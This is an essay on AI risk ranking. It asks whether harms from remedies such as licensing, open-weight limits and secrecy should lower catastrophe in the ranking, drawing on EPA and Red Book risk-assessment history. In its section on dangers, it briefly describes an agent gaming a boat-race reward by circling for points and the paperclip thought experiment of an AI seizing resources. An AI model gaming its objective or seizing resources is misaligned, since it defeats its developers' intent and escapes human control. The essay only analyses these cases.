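# Counting the harms of remedies when ranking AI risks: licensing, limits on open weights and secrecy

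## What the argument says and who makes it

People who fund, regulate or study artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide which of its dangers to take most seriously. Most rankings rest on estimates of how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Some writers who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe also count the harm that protective measures would do. They say that protection against the worst scenarios would require official permits to build AI systems, limits on sharing them and secrecy about how they work, and that such measures would put a powerful technology in the hands of a few companies and state agencies. They argue that a danger that calls for such protection should not be ranked first.

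Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI might cause a catastrophe, because people misuse it or because a system escapes human control, but nobody knows how likely that is.
2. If governments treat catastrophe as the leading danger, they will restrict who may build, hold or study powerful AI.
3. Such restrictions concentrate power: control over AI, markets or the state passes to fewer people, with fewer checks on them.
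4. Concentrated power is a grave harm in its own right, and possibly a worse one than the catastrophe.
5. Catastrophe should therefore not head the list of AI risks.

Evidence can help to settle whether restrictions concentrate power and how much harm that does. It is less clear that a harmful remedy is a reason to rank a danger lower. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a writer on AI policy, finds the case for worrying about catastrophic misuse "basically right". She rejects only its last point, that strict limits on access are the only way to manage the risk, because she expects such limits to be ineffective and to damage freedom. Those objections give no reason to think the misuse is less likely or less deadly.

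### The dangers and the remedies

Catastrophic misuse is the use of AI to deliberately cause harm on a very large scale. For example, a terrorist group might use an AI model to design and make a pathogen.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, defines misaligned AI as AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user because the goal or command did not capture what that person wanted. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay in April 2025. Misalignment in this sense involves no ill intent. For example, one agent built to win boat races in a game learned to circle a single area, hitting the same targets for points, and never reached the finish. In the catastrophic version, a famous thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources, including those that people need to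 survive, to make more paperclips.

Systemic risks are large harms that fall short of catastrophe and reach beyond the effects of any one AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor include entrenched discrimination, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and concentration of power. Their earlier article, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), gives a small example. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same candidate, whereas employers judging separately might have reached different decisions.

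The disputed remedies all limit who can obtain, use or examine powerful AI. Licensing requires official permission to build or release a model. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) describes one such proposal, the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. The white paper raised the option of requiring a licence to release the most capable models, and perhaps to develop them.

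Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model because its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, are public. Limits on open weights range from a legal ban to a company's own decision to withhold them, as OpenAI initially did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

Secrecy covers rules and practices that restrict who may know about, study or use advanced AI. One example is a gated release, in which a developer gives only selected users access to a model. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), about the reaction to Anthropic's AI model Mythos, warns that gated releases and export controls could consolidate power in a few companies and US agencies.

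Policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI are called nonproliferation, a term from nuclear weapons policy. They include licensing, export controls on chips and bans on open weights.

### The ranking in *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet, so a normal technology can still have major effects. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades while people keep control of it, and they present this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

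They go through five types of risk. For accidents, they expect market pressure to provide much of the prevention and safety regulation to fill the gaps. They describe arms races, in which competitors cut corners on safety, as an old problem that regulators have dealt with in industries from steamboats to aviation. They would place the main defences against misuse outside the model. A model cannot determine from a request for a persuasive email whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, so spam filters and browser protections have to stop the fraud.

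They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk of all. They define a risk as speculative if nobody yet knows whether its true size is zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on how events unfold and no such measurement can resolve it.

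Narayanan and Kapoor then turn to systemic risks, which they write "become far more important than the catastrophic ones" if AI is normal technology. They say this is because systemic risks arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests, and AI amplifies instabilities that society already has. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought rapid urbanisation, harsh working conditions and exploitation.

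That reason concerns the source of the harm and does not involve licences, bans or secret laboratories. Taken alone, it explains why systemic harms are likely but gives little ground for thinking that they outweigh a catastrophe. The claim that they do therefore depends mostly on the earlier case that catastrophic risks are either manageable or speculative.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, challenges that case by arguing that AI resembles nuclear war more than an asteroid. It argues that the outcome depends on billions of choices about deployment, and that no better instrument could measure it in advance. It also objects that a low probability does not settle how a risk should rank when the harm would be enormous. Both objections concern the size of the danger, and a person could raise them without holding any view on licensing.

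In the policy section that ends their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a dilemma: defences against the risks of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might worsen the risks of AI as a normal technology, and vice versa. Nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would increase market concentration and so aggravate the harms of a normal technology. Open-source AI would spread power more widely, but it could also release an uncontrollable system. They doubt that compromise will work, because protection against a superintelligence calls for central control of the technology, while protection against self-interested people and firms calls for dispersing it. A few measures, such as greater transparency from developers, avoid the dilemma.

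Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions prove wrong, and that people with different values can accept. They don't use cost-benefit analysis to choose between policies because they think probability estimates of AI risk have no sound basis. They also see requiring licences as different in kind from funding defences, because a licence restricts freedom. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

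They conclude that policymakers should reject nonproliferation. They argue that enforcement would fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the costs keep falling. They also argue that the attempt would leave many applications dependent on a few models, so attackers could exploit a model's flaws in all of them at once. They would instead focus policy on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

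Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the dangers therefore shapes their view of the remedies. They first judge that systemic harms matter most, and then count it against a policy if it would add to those harms.

### Where the remedy comes close to moving the danger

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to reasoning the other way round when they discuss bioterrorism. They grant that "the risk of bioweapons is real" and that bioterrorists will probably find some use for language models. But they write that this does not make bioterror an AI risk "any more than it is an ...". Information about bioweapons is already online, and existing defences, such as restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment, would also work against attackers who use AI. They add that it would be "highly counterproductive" to relabel existing risks as AI risks and favour AI-specific measures.

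This passage is part of their case against nonproliferation, and it takes one of the deadliest items off the list of AI risks. Part of the reasoning is about the danger, since the marginal risk, meaning what AI adds beyond existing tools, may be small if the information is available anyway. The rest is about which remedy works and what people would do if they accepted the label, neither of which bears on how many people an AI-assisted attack might kill.

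*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the opposite judgement, treating biosecurity as the most concrete of the catastrophic risks because it needs no autonomous machine. AI only has to lower the skill required to design and synthesise a pathogen, and frontier models already give meaningful help with this. But the paper also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions on resilience and decentralisation could hold without the premise that AI is normal. If so, a reader can accept their remedies and still reject their ranking of the risks.

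Concentration of power also blurs the line between risks and the harms of remedies, since it is both a listed systemic risk and a side effect of nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a company so large that its carelessness might bring down civilisation with it, and they call such concentration a bigger problem than the possibility of AI accidents. Anyone who includes the power that licences would create under that risk is counting a harm of the remedy in the ranking. Their reason for the ranking does not require this, because private firms can accumulate power without a licensing law.

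"AI as Normal Technology" presents the statement that AI is normal technology as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. Its ranking of risks holds only "if AI is normal technology". The prediction is enough to support the ranking, and that is the more natural way to read the condition. If the condition also included the prescription, a view about policy would already be part of the premise.

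Narayanan had gone further in 2023, after a group of AI industry leaders and researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that they were not convinced. Much of their case concerns likelihood and timing. They argue that a malicious or reckless person with AI's help could do the feared damage well before a rogue system could, and that existing systems already cause harm that governments could reduce now.

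Lazar and colleagues also argued that attention to rogue AI might make the likelier risks worse, because industry leaders who signed the statement had proposed regulations that "would further cement their power". Here the harm of a remedy does count against the rank of a danger. However, they were ranking dangers as global priorities, meaning the most important and most urgent problems that humanity faces, and urgency depends partly on what anyone can usefully do at present.

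By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were stating their position differently. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL and set out its outlook in four theses. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative technology. The second is that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than progress in capabilities will. The third is that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. The fourth is that the defence against AI risks should be a broad portfolio, with alignment as only one part and resilience, the most neglected part, at the centre.

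None of the four theses places systemic risks above catastrophic ones. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, and accept that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time. They work on defences beyond alignment and nonproliferation because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) similarly argues that nonproliferation gains a few months at most. These claims are about what a remedy can achieve, so someone who ranked catastrophic risks first could accept all of them.

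### When the remedy is the larger catastrophe

In two older, bolder versions of the argument, the remedy could itself cause a disaster as large as the one it is meant to prevent. The first is "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan barely discusses AI. He asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which killed more than 100 million civilians, did not last.

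Caplan argues that totalitarian systems have softened through succession. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, but their successors had lost faith in the system, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off from those countries, but then it stagnates and its rivals overtake it. A totalitarian world state would have no rivals and no freer countries to be compared with, so it could last indefinitely. Caplan concludes that world government is the most dangerous political development, and that fear of global threats could help produce it.

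Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, raised the objection that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but that if it later decayed, no free country would remain outside it as a safety valve.

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Caplan estimates probabilities, though he admits he is guessing. He gives a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one.

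If unification causes the whole of that difference, a remedy that required world government would have to cut the chance of some equally bad catastrophe by about 25 percentage points to be worth having. This is a high bar, but it doesn't change the probability of the other catastrophe. Caplan concedes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, "a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil".

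Caplan makes a separate argument in the chapter that does bear on the danger. He thinks history shows that "moderation and inaction are underrated", since few problems proved as intolerable as they seemed at the time. If past alarms were exaggerated, that would be a fair reason to lower the next alarming estimate. His main example, however, is that countries that did nothing about poverty often grew rich, while countries that waged total war on it often starved. A government has decades to notice and correct a mistake about poverty, but it could not correct one that led to extinction, so the record applies poorly to extinction risk.

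Caplan did not treat his own scenario as an emergency either. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he wrote that he had never lost sleep over the prospect of campaigns against climate change or asteroids ending in totalitarian rule. Nuclear war was the only threat in the book that concerned him. AI was among the threats he dismissed. He compared it with the risk of air travel and did not mention any remedy.

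Jeremy Howard, of the AI research group fast.ai, applied the argument to AI in July 2023, in an essay that began as a critical review of the *Frontier AI Regulation* white paper. Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose AI model that is incapable of harm, just as nobody can make such a pen or computer. A regulator who insists on a guarantee of safety must therefore keep the model from the public and let people use only a narrow service built on it, while insiders at the licensed companies keep the full version.

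If AI becomes extremely powerful, those insiders gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. People who want power then have a strong incentive to steal the model, bribe someone who has it, or seek a seat on the licensing body. An organisation with about $100 million could train its own model. Howard argues that the restriction fails to keep AI from dangerous people and denies it to the researchers and citizens who might have defended society against them.

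Howard then considers two futures. In one, progress stalls and licensing proves unnecessary. The result is some regulatory capture, in which the leading companies shape the rules to their own advantage, and he thinks "we can live with it". In the other, AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, and the same rules could lead to "the destruction of society".

The argument is awkward for anyone who wants to use it to rank the dangers of AI lower, because the harm of licensing grows with the power of AI. Licensing would therefore do the most harm in the same circumstances in which misuse and loss of control would be most serious. A reader who concludes that AI is not much of a threat has dropped the assumption that AI will be powerful, which is what made licensing look so dangerous.

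Howard offers one direct reason for calm, a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 per cent. Progress since 2023 has made that figure hard to defend, but his argument about concentrated power does not depend on it. He also compares regulation with medicine, where the cure can be worse than the disease. A treatment's side effects can be a reason to withhold it, but they do not show that the disease is less serious.

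These writers use the harms of a remedy in different ways. Toner counts them as a reason against the remedy. Caplan adds them to the list of risks as a new one, and Lazar and colleagues treat them as a reason to rank an existing risk lower. Which of these uses, if any, is legitimate?

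## Deciding what is being ranked: a danger, a problem or an action

Whether a remedy's harms belong in a ranking depends on whether it ranks dangers, problems or actions. When people call something "the top AI risk", they may mean that it threatens the most harm, that more work on it would do the most good, or that governments should act on it first. These rankings can differ. A supervolcano is a greater danger than an unguarded railway crossing, but a government that can do almost nothing about the volcano may sensibly spend its next million dollars on the crossing.

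### Three rankings and their formulas

A danger ranking orders risks by how likely and how severe they are under a stated policy. The simplest score is the expected loss:

Danger = probability × loss

The probability is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period. The loss is the size of the harm if it happens, measured in a unit that all the risks share, such as lives. An analyst has to state the policy because every estimate assumes one. The chance of a bioterror attack, for example, depends on who can buy dangerous materials. Analysts usually assume that present rules continue and that governments do nothing more.

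An action ranking orders specific measures by their benefits minus their costs:

Action value = reduction in expected loss − direct cost − countervailing harm

An analyst finds the reduction by subtracting the expected loss with the measure in force from the expected loss without it. The direct cost covers money, staff time and the useful products that people go without. Countervailing harm is the expected loss from any risk that the measure creates or increases. For a licensing law, inspectors' salaries and applicants' paperwork are direct costs, and any concentration of power that follows is a countervailing harm.

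A problem ranking orders risks by how much good further work on them would do. If someone already knows what to do, the score is the value of doing it:

Problem value = value of the best available action

If nobody has a good action yet, the work may be research, and its value lies in the better choice that it makes possible:

Value of further work = expected value of the best action afterwards − value of the best action now − cost of the work

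A remedy's harms are part of the formula for actions, and they affect the ranking of problems through the best action, but they are not part of the formula for danger. If an economist found that licensing was ten times as harmful as everyone had thought, the chance that a terrorist group uses AI to make a pathogen under present law would not change, because the group's abilities do not depend on the side effects of a law that has not been passed.

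A remedy can still affect a ranking of dangers once a government adopts it, because the ranking then assumes a different policy. Under the new law, misuse may be less likely and concentration of power more likely, which may reverse their order. These effects are no reason to lower the estimate for misuse in a world without the law.

In a problem ranking, a remedy's harms count only if that remedy is the best one available. If a gentler measure does more net good than licensing, the harms of licensing don't affect the score. Doing nothing is always possible, so a terrible remedy cannot make a problem's value negative. When every known remedy is harmful, research into a better one may be worth more than usual, and the problem may rise in the ranking. It falls only if the known remedies are poor and there is little hope of finding better ones.

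The objections from Toner, Caplan, and Lazar and colleagues belong in different rankings. Toner's objections to limits on access belong in an action ranking, where they lower the place of those limits. Caplan's totalitarian world government has its own probability and loss, so it can be ranked as a separate danger. Lazar and colleagues were ranking global priorities, which is close to ranking problems, so the harm of regulation can count. But they would also have to show that attention to extinction could not produce anything better than the regulations they feared.

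### How the Red Book separated the estimate from the decision

US regulators faced the same question over chemicals that might cause cancer. Critics who disliked a regulation often attacked the risk estimate behind it, and a bill before Congress would have moved risk estimation out of the regulatory agencies. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book.

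The National Academies' chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment* defines risk assessment as describing the harm that exposure to a hazard may do to people's health. The assessor asks whether a substance causes a disease, how the number of cases rises with the dose, and how much of the substance people take in, then combines the answers into an estimate. The chapter assigns the costs of control and the political and social consequences to risk management, which is the choice among possible regulations.

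The committee's lead recommendation, in the National Academies' chapter *Recommendations*, was that agencies keep "a clear conceptual distinction" between the two, partly to protect public trust. If people see that a regulation's economic or political effects have influenced the science, they stop believing the estimate, and the regulation may lose legitimacy. The committee thought even the appearance of such influence could do this damage. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), took a stricter line the same year. In a speech quoted in *Regulation*'s article *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991), he called for assessment to rest on "scientific evidence and scientific consensus only". EPA endorsed the committee's distinction for its own use in 1984.

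The Red Book relied on written assessments, outside reviewers and uniform guidelines rather than separating the two groups of staff. The committee surveyed the agencies and found no clear evidence that separate offices protected the estimates from influence. Separation also makes assessment harder, because an assessor has to know which regulations are under discussion to work out how much exposure would remain under each. The same calculation gives the reduction in expected loss in the formula for actions.

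The committee also denied that assessment could be free of policy. When the science does not settle a question, an assessor has to choose among plausible assumptions, some of which give higher estimates than others. An agency may choose cautious assumptions for every chemical, or it may choose assumptions that give lower estimates for the substances it does not want to regulate. If it does the latter, its objection to the remedy has lowered its estimate of the danger, and people who read only the final figure cannot tell.

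The risk analyst Warner North explained in the National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the remedy for this was to settle such choices in advance through a general policy that is consistent with the science and allows exceptions on scientific grounds. This would keep individual assessors, or managers with a view about one regulation, from deciding them case by case. A group ranking the dangers of AI could likewise fix its time period, its unit of loss and its rules for limited evidence before anyone discusses licences.

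### What the EPA's ranking of 31 problems left out

In 1986 and 1987 the EPA produced something close to a pure danger ranking. About 75 managers and experts spent some nine months comparing 31 environmental problems, from air pollution to pesticide residues on food, and published the results as *Unfinished Business*. Richard Morgenstern, who directed the agency's Office of Policy Analysis, described the project in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987).

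The participants ranked the problems separately for cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and effects on welfare such as poor visibility and damaged materials, and never added the four scores together. No problem ranked high on all four lists. Global warming, for instance, ranked fairly high for ecosystems and welfare but low for both kinds of health risk. To make a single list, they would have had to decide how much ecological damage equals a case of cancer. Anyone who wants to put deaths from a pandemic and the loss of political freedom on one scale has the same difficulty.

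The project did not consider how far each risk could be controlled, either technically or at a reasonable cost. It also left out the benefits of the activities that caused the risks, and whether the EPA had legal authority to act. According to Morgenstern, ignoring control made the work manageable. It also made the project "less threatening to participants", because the results did not translate directly into recommended priorities. A manager could admit that a rival's problem was larger without giving up any of the budget.

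The agency's efforts differed greatly from the ranking. Indoor radon, other indoor air pollution, damage to the ozone layer and global warming posed relatively high risks but received little attention. Hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks received a great deal of attention, although their risks ranked medium or low. The agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' estimates.

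Morgenstern did not conclude that the agency had its priorities wrong. The participants had estimated the risks that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because a costly programme was already controlling it. For example, cutting the programme that controlled water pollution from factories and cities could have brought that danger back. Similarly, if few people misuse an AI model while its developer restricts access, the low figure measures the danger with the restriction in place, so it cannot show that the restriction is unnecessary.

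Morgenstern needed two more assumptions to move from ranking dangers to setting priorities. He suspected that the first dollars spent on any problem do more good than later ones, and that early steps against a large neglected risk, such as research and public education, are cheap for what they achieve. He therefore favoured moving effort towards high-risk problems that were receiving little of it, though he admitted that the EPA had not done the analysis to confirm this. Anyone who argues from "catastrophe is the largest AI danger" to "catastrophe deserves the next dollar" relies on similar assumptions and should state them.

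The EPA's Science Advisory Board, a group of outside experts, reviewed the exercise in its 1990 report *Reducing Risk*. The board praised the attempt but found that the list mixed pollutants, sources of pollution and groups of exposed people, which made many comparisons shaky. The list also omitted serious problems such as habitat loss, partly because its compilers had drawn the categories to match existing laws and programmes. Lists of AI risks can also mix different kinds of category. "Misuse" describes what people do and "concentration of power" describes a result, so one event could belong to both.

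In its first recommendation, the board changed what was being ranked by telling the agency to direct its efforts to the "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction". These depend on what people can do about a risk as well as on its size. The board kept the estimates of danger, because working out how much a measure reduces a risk requires an estimate of the risk itself.

Several states then ran the two stages in order. In Vermont, according to Minard's *A focus on risk*, technical groups and a citizens' committee ranked the state's environmental problems in 1990, and a separate phase on how to manage them followed in 1991. After a year of study, the citizens ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the most serious risks and put contaminated drinking water in the middle. In an informal survey, Vermonters had feared contaminated water most and indoor air pollution least.

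When critics say a regulator has the wrong priorities, it can be unclear whether they object to the danger it chose or to the action it took. In *Getting Our Priorities Straight* (Driesen, 2001), the legal scholar David Driesen distinguishes between putting tasks in order, selecting some and dropping others, and allocating money or time among them. He argues that prominent critics of US regulation, including Stephen Breyer and Cass Sunstein, inferred bad priorities from rules that cost a great deal for each life saved. Driesen holds that a high cost per life saved is evidence about how strict a rule should be, but cannot show that the regulator chose the wrong hazard. By the same reasoning, evidence that an AI licensing scheme would cost too much supports a looser scheme or none, but does not settle whether the danger it addresses is the largest.

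### Starting from solutions

Some critics disagreed with the starting point of the exercise. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, brought them together with the EPA's planners for three days in November 1992. The papers appeared in 1994 as *Worst Things First?*, edited by Finkel and Golding. The title refers to the disputed policy that a government should tackle the largest risks first.

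The book presents three rivals to the EPA's approach, each followed by a reply. Barry Commoner, a biologist, argued for preventing pollution at its source. Robert Bullard, a sociologist, argued for correcting the unequal burden that pollution places on poor and minority communities. Nicholas Ashford, a scholar of technology policy, argued for rules that push industry to innovate. Some participants asked whether ranking problems was an intellectual exercise when the country needed solutions. Most agreed that there was more than one legitimate way to direct the nation's resources, but they disagreed about how those ways fitted together.

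Mary O'Brien, who had spent a decade working on alternatives to toxic chemicals, proposed replacing risk assessment with "alternatives assessment" as a guide to decisions. People would compare the ways of meeting a need rather than starting by asking how much harm is acceptable. A paper mill, for example, would look at ways to make pulp without chlorine before calculating a tolerable dose.

Defenders of ranking answered the complaint that government should solve every problem and rank none. Minard observed that officials already set priorities every day, too often with little information and no deliberate choice of criteria. That is a fair reply to someone who refuses to rank at all, but a weaker one to O'Brien, who could accept that resources are limited and still prefer to compare remedies.

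Adam Finkel, one of the book's editors, later developed his own version, solution-focused risk assessment. In 2011 he proposed that regulators start by asking how good the possible solutions are, and study the problem only as much as they need to choose among them. He expected this to end long analyses and reveal measures that reduce several risks at once. The summary of the National Academies' report *Science and Decisions* (2009) gives an example of a long analysis: the EPA had been assessing the solvent trichloroethylene since the 1980s and did not expect to finish until 2010.

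Finkel had worked on such rules at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, and his evidence on side effects bears on the formula for actions. When the agency moved to restrict the solvent methylene chloride, one objection was that factories would switch to a flammable substitute and cause fires. In slides hosted by ASU College of Law (2014), Finkel counted 46 US accidents involving acetone, a flammable solvent, between 1990 and 2004. None involved a use for which methylene chloride had been the usual solvent, and the overall accident rate fell after the rule.

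Another substitution did cause harm. After the rule took effect, manufacturers promoted 1-bromopropane, an unregulated solvent that damaged some workers' nerves and later caused cancer in laboratory animals. An analyst could therefore have misjudged the rule either by accepting the prediction about fires, which did not come true, or by ignoring substitution altogether. Predictions of countervailing harm need their own evidence. This applies to the warning that licensing will concentrate power as much as to the warning that AI will help a terrorist, and neither harm should be counted in full simply because it is alarming.

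*Comments on Dr. Finkel's Paper on Solution Focused Risk Assessment (SFRA)* (2011), a published reply, presents Finkel's proposal as a change from the Red Book in when assessors consider possible remedies. Similarly, the *Science and Decisions* committee, on which Finkel served, kept the Red Book's model of assessment but wanted analysts to identify the options first, so that an assessment would compare them and not become an end in itself. EPA later adopted this emphasis in its own framework, which has assessors identify management options early.

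A solution-first method still needs an estimate of the danger, because its central quantity, the reduction in expected loss, depends on how likely and how large the loss is. The estimate matters less in two cases. If one measure does better than another at every plausible probability, we can choose between them without settling the probability. If two measures reduce the same risk by different amounts at equal cost, we only need to know the difference between the reductions. Neither case applies when choosing between a measure against pandemics and a measure against monopoly.

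The Red Book's worry also applies when assessors begin with a list of remedies. They know from the start which answers would support which remedy, so they may be more tempted to shade their estimates. Written assumptions and outside review can help guard against this, and discussing options earlier is worth the extra work.

Starting with solutions is an appealing approach for AI. *A solution-focused comparative risk assessment* applied it to synthetic biology, another emerging technology, comparing engineered organisms with conventional methods. Narayanan and Kapoor's search for policies that suit any forecast is similar. Such a search can produce a good ranking of actions even when little is known about the danger. But the ranking is not evidence that the danger is small, because the method works by leaving that question open.

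### Can the cost of a mistake enter the estimate itself?

The best philosophical case for considering the harms of remedies earlier is the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner set it out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses even though evidence never proves one completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be.

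Rudner argued that people should demand very strong evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. He also wondered how sure Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

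Applied to AI, the argument seems to help the critics of licensing. If wrongly accepting that AI threatens catastrophe would lead to laws that concentrate power, that mistake would do serious harm, so people should demand more evidence before accepting the claim.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to act on the figure. One hypothesis may matter to many decisions, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. Jeffrey imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A physician deciding whether to inoculate a child and a veterinarian deciding whether to inoculate a monkey can use the same probability, but they should not require the same degree of safety.

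A short calculation shows where the cost of error goes on this view. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L its loss, r the share of the expected loss that a remedy would remove, and K the remedy's total cost, countervailing harm included. The remedy is worth adopting when

p × r × L > K, or equivalently p > K ÷ (r × L)

The right-hand side of the second form is the threshold, the lowest probability of the danger that justifies the remedy. If a remedy would remove half of the expected loss and its total cost equals 1 per cent of L, the threshold is 2 per cent. If further side effects double the total cost, the threshold rises to 4 per cent. Someone who puts the danger at 3 per cent should then oppose a remedy they would have supported at the lower threshold, even though their estimate of the danger has not changed.

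The calculation assumes that the remedy causes harm K whether or not the danger is real. But some of the harm from licensing may depend on how powerful AI becomes. Howard's argument implies that this harm would be worst if AI became extremely powerful, so an analyst would have to multiply that part of K by the probability of very powerful AI, just as the analyst would multiply the loss from a catastrophe by the probability of the catastrophe.

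Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists should just report probabilities. He argued that reporting a probability means accepting the claim that it has that value, so scientists must still decide whether the evidence for that claim is sufficient. Jeffrey answered that holding a degree of confidence is different from accepting a further hypothesis about it. A forecaster can be 70 per cent confident of rain without accepting, as a separate finding, that 70 is the right number.

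Heather Douglas raised a harder problem for Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She showed that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which growths were tumours. Counting the doubtful growths as malignant makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless chemical, while leaving them out makes regulators more likely to permit a dangerous one. Pathologists can't pass this choice to policymakers, because policymakers see only the count.

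An example in the Red Book shows how much such choices can matter. Scientists used three mathematical models to estimate the dose of a carcinogen that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. The models gave 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, so the largest dose was 90 times the smallest. The National Academies committee explained that several such models may fit the animal data about equally well, and that an experiment large enough to tell them apart by fit would be impractical. An analyst can exclude some models as biologically implausible and report the results of the rest side by side. But a regulator who needs one figure has to choose, and Minard acknowledged that even the EPA's standard method for cancer meant choosing to err towards overstating the risk.

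Douglas therefore weakens the claim that an estimate can be wholly free of values. Her point matters for catastrophic AI because the evidence is thin. For example, an analyst has to decide whether a model that helps a novice with laboratory questions in a test would also help a terrorist in practice, and can't tell from the results how much weight to give the test.

### What a costly remedy changes for AI

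The argument does support a higher bar for restrictive action. A rule requiring developers to report accidents costs little and takes away little freedom, so a modest probability of catastrophe can justify it. A ban on open weights should need stronger grounds. A person can consistently regard the danger as sufficient reason to fund research but not to impose a ban, just as Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian can need different degrees of confidence in the same vaccine.

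Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to licensing makes the most sense as an argument about ranking actions, not dangers. Their rule against restricting freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs sets a high standard for measures such as licensing. If they are also right to distrust probability estimates of AI risk, no estimate may be good enough to meet that standard. But unreliable estimates are equally poor evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, so distrusting them leaves the danger's rank unsettled rather than lowering it.

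Failing to show that AI is dangerous enough to justify a ban does not show that it is safe enough to ignore. The two claims are separate, and the evidence each one needs depends on the harm of being wrong about it. The claim about a ban needs stronger evidence if the restrictions would be harmful, and the claim that AI is safe needs stronger evidence because an error could lead to many deaths, much as with Rudner's drug. When the evidence is weak, a careful person may accept neither claim.

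People who favour precaution can make the opposite mistake, treating a reason to act early as evidence of greater danger. The Science Advisory Board wrote in 1990 that some long-term, widespread problems should count as relatively high-risk even on incomplete data, and that action against them should be seen as "a kind of insurance premium". A danger ranking should include the extent of the damage and the recovery time, since both are part of the loss. Incomplete data may justify acting early, because waiting could be harmful, but they do not make the disaster more probable.

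Douglas's point about hidden choices supports a narrower allowance. Where two assumptions are equally plausible, an analyst may choose the one whose errors would do less damage, as long as readers can see that choice. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas limits the role of values: they may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but they may not replace evidence. A comparative ranking also requires analysts to treat the dangers consistently. Leaning towards caution for every danger may leave the order unchanged, but if analysts choose milder assumptions only for the dangers whose remedies they dislike, they change the order for a reason unrelated to the dangers. They may do so unknowingly, through motivated disbelief.

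Lowering the probability of catastrophe because licensing would concentrate power also distorts the later decision about whether to license. The formula for actions already subtracts countervailing harm, so an analyst who lowers the probability and then applies the formula counts the concentration of power twice. The lower probability also makes every other measure against the catastrophe look less valuable, including those that concentrate no power.

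## Choosing which remedy to weigh against the danger

Anyone who uses the formula for actions has to apply it to a particular remedy, and the answer can depend on which remedy they choose. A critic may show that the harshest measure available, such as requiring government permission for every new model, would do more harm than good. The danger may still justify a milder measure. A ban on cars would do too much harm, but few people would give up on road safety for that reason, since seat belts are available.

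People who want action can make the opposite mistake by naming a cheap and popular measure, such as publishing safety tests, and assuming it will deal with the danger.

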